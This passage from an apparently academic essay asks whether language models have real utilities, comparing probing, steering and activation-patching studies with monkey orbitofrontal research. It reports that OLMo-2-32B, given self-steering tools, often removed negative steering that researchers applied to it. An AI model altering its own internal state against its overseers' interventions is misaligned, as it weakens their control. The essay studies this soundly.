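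An electrode in OFC excites the cells for both juices, but in a language model researchers can steer each option separately. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. When the change was 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The result held for 150 pairs of tasks, including pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing these results, partly because stronger steering made the model's text less coherent.

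The earlier write-up found a much weaker effect. Steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, even on 300 pairs of tasks selected because the model was already undecided between them. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31 of 62, near the point where preferences are easiest to predict. The later study found that steering works best at layer 23 and has most of its effect between layers 17 and 26.

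Another experiment suggests why steering works best in the earlier layers. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations from the end of that message, and pasted them into the original run. Doing this at a single layer between 28 and 34 usually switched the model's choice. It almost never did so at layers up to 24 or from 35 on. The model thus seems to form its choice after the layers where steering the tasks matters most. In a smaller follow-up, pasting the activations flipped about 84% of choices when the two runs had the same tasks, and about 31% when the tasks were unrelated. Some of the stored information must therefore be about position, meaning "take the first one" or "take the second one", much like the location signals that complicate the goods view of monkey OFC.

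Two further results limit what steering shows. The probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken steering. Still, a signal that predicts choices very well may have little influence on them, or at least little that this method can reveal. And when the researchers removed the direction from Gemma, its choices stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices. The signal can sway Gemma's choices, but Gemma makes nearly all the same choices without it. Similarly, well-trained rats could still choose between food pellets with OFC silenced. A realist can reply that other directions also carry value, since several predict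 preferences, but would have to specify which ones before the next experiment.

Berg and Kaiser tested causation differently, by holding every word fixed. They built a direction from short passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as contentment and dread. Each model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, like Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote about its experience there. In the best-controlled version, the model wrote everything without steering, then reread the text while the researchers steered it only during the parts about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model to choose a zone.

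The words were the same in every condition, so any effect had to come from the intermediate results that a model stores as it reads. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it avoid the zone. Higher doses had stronger effects, and random directions had much smaller ones. A hidden state can therefore become attached to an arbitrary label and influence a later choice. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues had almost complete control, so the two methods may not act on the same signal.

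Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools for steering itself. It often removed negative steering, especially at higher doses, and it removed negative steering more often than random steering. But it did not tend to give itself positive steering. Animals usually work both to escape bad states and to obtain good ones, so the model's behavior only partly resembles theirs.

### Values or a policy

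There is a sense in which every language model contains utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the scores a model gives to possible next tokens form an exact random utility representation. If a model has to answer A or B, and we ignore other tokens, the probability of A is

P(A) = *e*<sup>*u*<sub>A</sub>/*τ*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*<sub>A</sub>/*τ*</sup> + *e*<sup>*u*<sub>B</sub>/*τ*</sup>),

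where the *u*s are the scores and *τ*, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Scores of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1 give A a probability of 73%. Adding random noise of a particular shape to each score and picking the larger total would give exactly the same probabilities.

The scores exist inside the model and cause its choices, but this doesn't establish that utility is real. The same result holds for any model that turns scores into probabilities this way, including one whose developers simply trained it to answer B. A policy is also a set of scores that produces choices. The question is whether the scores belong to the options or only to the answers "A" and "B".

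Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. The models always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above a worse one, and their preferences were rarely circular. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the labels. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, the models ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12, and at 0.12 the odds changed by a factor of about fifteen. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. By contrast, offer value cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded to a juice the same way regardless of which other juice was available.

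The probe scores from the middle layers are better candidates for values, since they come from tasks the model has seen one at a time. To test whether such probes detect values in particular, researchers could train two networks on the same choices as a control, one with an explicit output for the value of each option and the other with only a policy. They would know where the first network's values were, so they could check whether probing and steering identified those numbers or others that correlate with them. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

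Probing alone probably would not distinguish the two networks. Suppose both learn to choose between pictures that stand for different amounts of juice. To choose well, the policy network must also distinguish three drops from two, so a probe could read an amount for each picture from either network. Kirin also points out that a linear probe trained on the difference between two options computes *w* · (*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the options' activations and *w* is the list of weights. This equals *w* · *a* − *w* · *b*, so the probe will always seem to have found a separate score for each option, even if the model represents only a comparison. Kirin trained nonlinear networks to tell these possibilities apart, but one that scored each reply separately did about as well as one that read both together (64.9% against 65.6%).

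*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "value neurons" inside language models that predict the expected value of the model's current state, and "dopamine neurons" that predict errors in this value at each step of reasoning. The names come from neuroscience. Even if they are apt, the value neurons correspond to the single value an actor-critic learner estimates for its current state, not to a value for each option.

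Training that adjusts only a policy can produce something like a value signal. Berg and Kaiser tested OLMo-2-32B at several stages of training. Hidden steering had almost no effect on the base model's choices and only a small effect after the model had learned to imitate good replies. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without training a separate value output. A value signal in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained the model to compute values.

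### Preferences that do not motivate

If utility is real, we might expect it to affect other behavior as well as answers to questions about preference. Monkeys lick longer before receiving a juice they want, and rats respond faster for a larger reward. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests seven language models for a similar effect.

The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other language models judged which entry was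 better without seeing the promise.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is not statistically distinguishable from 50%, which would mean no difference. The models could have written better, since an explicit appeal improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful. But their own rankings made no difference, and they wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help either.

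A realist can object that Zhou and Ackerman measured no internal signal and that Glimcher's theory is about choice, not effort. The signal that Gilg and colleagues found might affect which task a model chooses without affecting how well it does the task. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. But naming a favourite is still stating a preference, and if a utility predicts only stated preferences, an as-if model explains them just as well.

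### One model, many personas

A language model can play many characters, or personas, and their preferences may conflict. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each, supplied a reply that did what the task asked, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma:

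| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, but its ranking reversed when the model played a character with opposite tastes. The text encoder's ranking did not reverse, so the content of the conversation does not easily explain the result. A persona without cruel tastes reduced the gap in Gemma but did not reverse it. The clear reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

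The probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities for individual tasks, but only weakly. Its scores correlated with those utilities at 0.24, explaining about 6% of the variation, while the assistant's own utilities correlated with them at −0.15. In the earlier write-up, the probe's correlation was −0.16 with a prompt for the same character, so the later success looks fragile. When Gilg and colleagues gave Qwen a sadistic character through further training instead of a prompt, the assistant's probe did not predict its preferences at all (−0.10). Preferences were easier to predict after smaller changes of character in another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

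Steering experiments suggest that different personas at least partly share a signal that favours whichever option it is attached to. Steering the harmless task could make the evil persona choose it, against the prompt. The direction therefore seems to do more than make a model follow its persona prompt more closely, although that could explain why steering also made the evil persona more evil in open-ended conversation.

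It is hard for a realist to say whose utilities these are. A novelist can work out what a villain would want without wanting it, so brain activity that tracked the villain's utilities would not reveal the novelist's own. A language model may likewise have no preferences of its own behind the characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath all the personas and found no clear sign of one. Similarly, in Berg and Kaiser's work with zones, hidden steering had about the same effect when the text described another person's visit, and also shifted the model's predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. The model seems to mark the zone as good for anyone, rather than record how its own visit went.

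### Better and worse evidence than brains provide

Language models remove several obstacles that neuroscientists face. Researchers recorded a few hundred cells in most of the monkey experiments, but they can record all of a model's activations. They can run the same text twice, changing only one thing, whereas a monkey is never in exactly the same state on two trials. Berg and Kaiser's comparison of identical words with different hidden histories would be impossible in an animal. Researchers can also steer one option without steering the other, copy a choice from one run into another, and test the same model before and after each stage of training.

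Value signals are harder to interpret in a language model than in a monkey because the model's training text is full of people saying what is good, bad, tempting or disgusting. The model must represent these judgements to predict the text, whether or not they affect its own choices. This could explain why the probe worked fairly well on Gemma before its assistant training. A model also has no thirst that researchers can satisfy, so they usually change its preferences by describing new ones in words, and the probe may detect only those words.

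One way to avoid this problem is to look for value signals using reward instead of description. Berg and Kaiser cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, who took activations from rewarded and punished behaviour in a neutral task. The resulting directions aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected behaviour such as backtracking. To test for value, researchers could use reward alone to train a model to prefer one of two meaningless symbols, then reverse the rewards and check whether the signal changes before the choices do.
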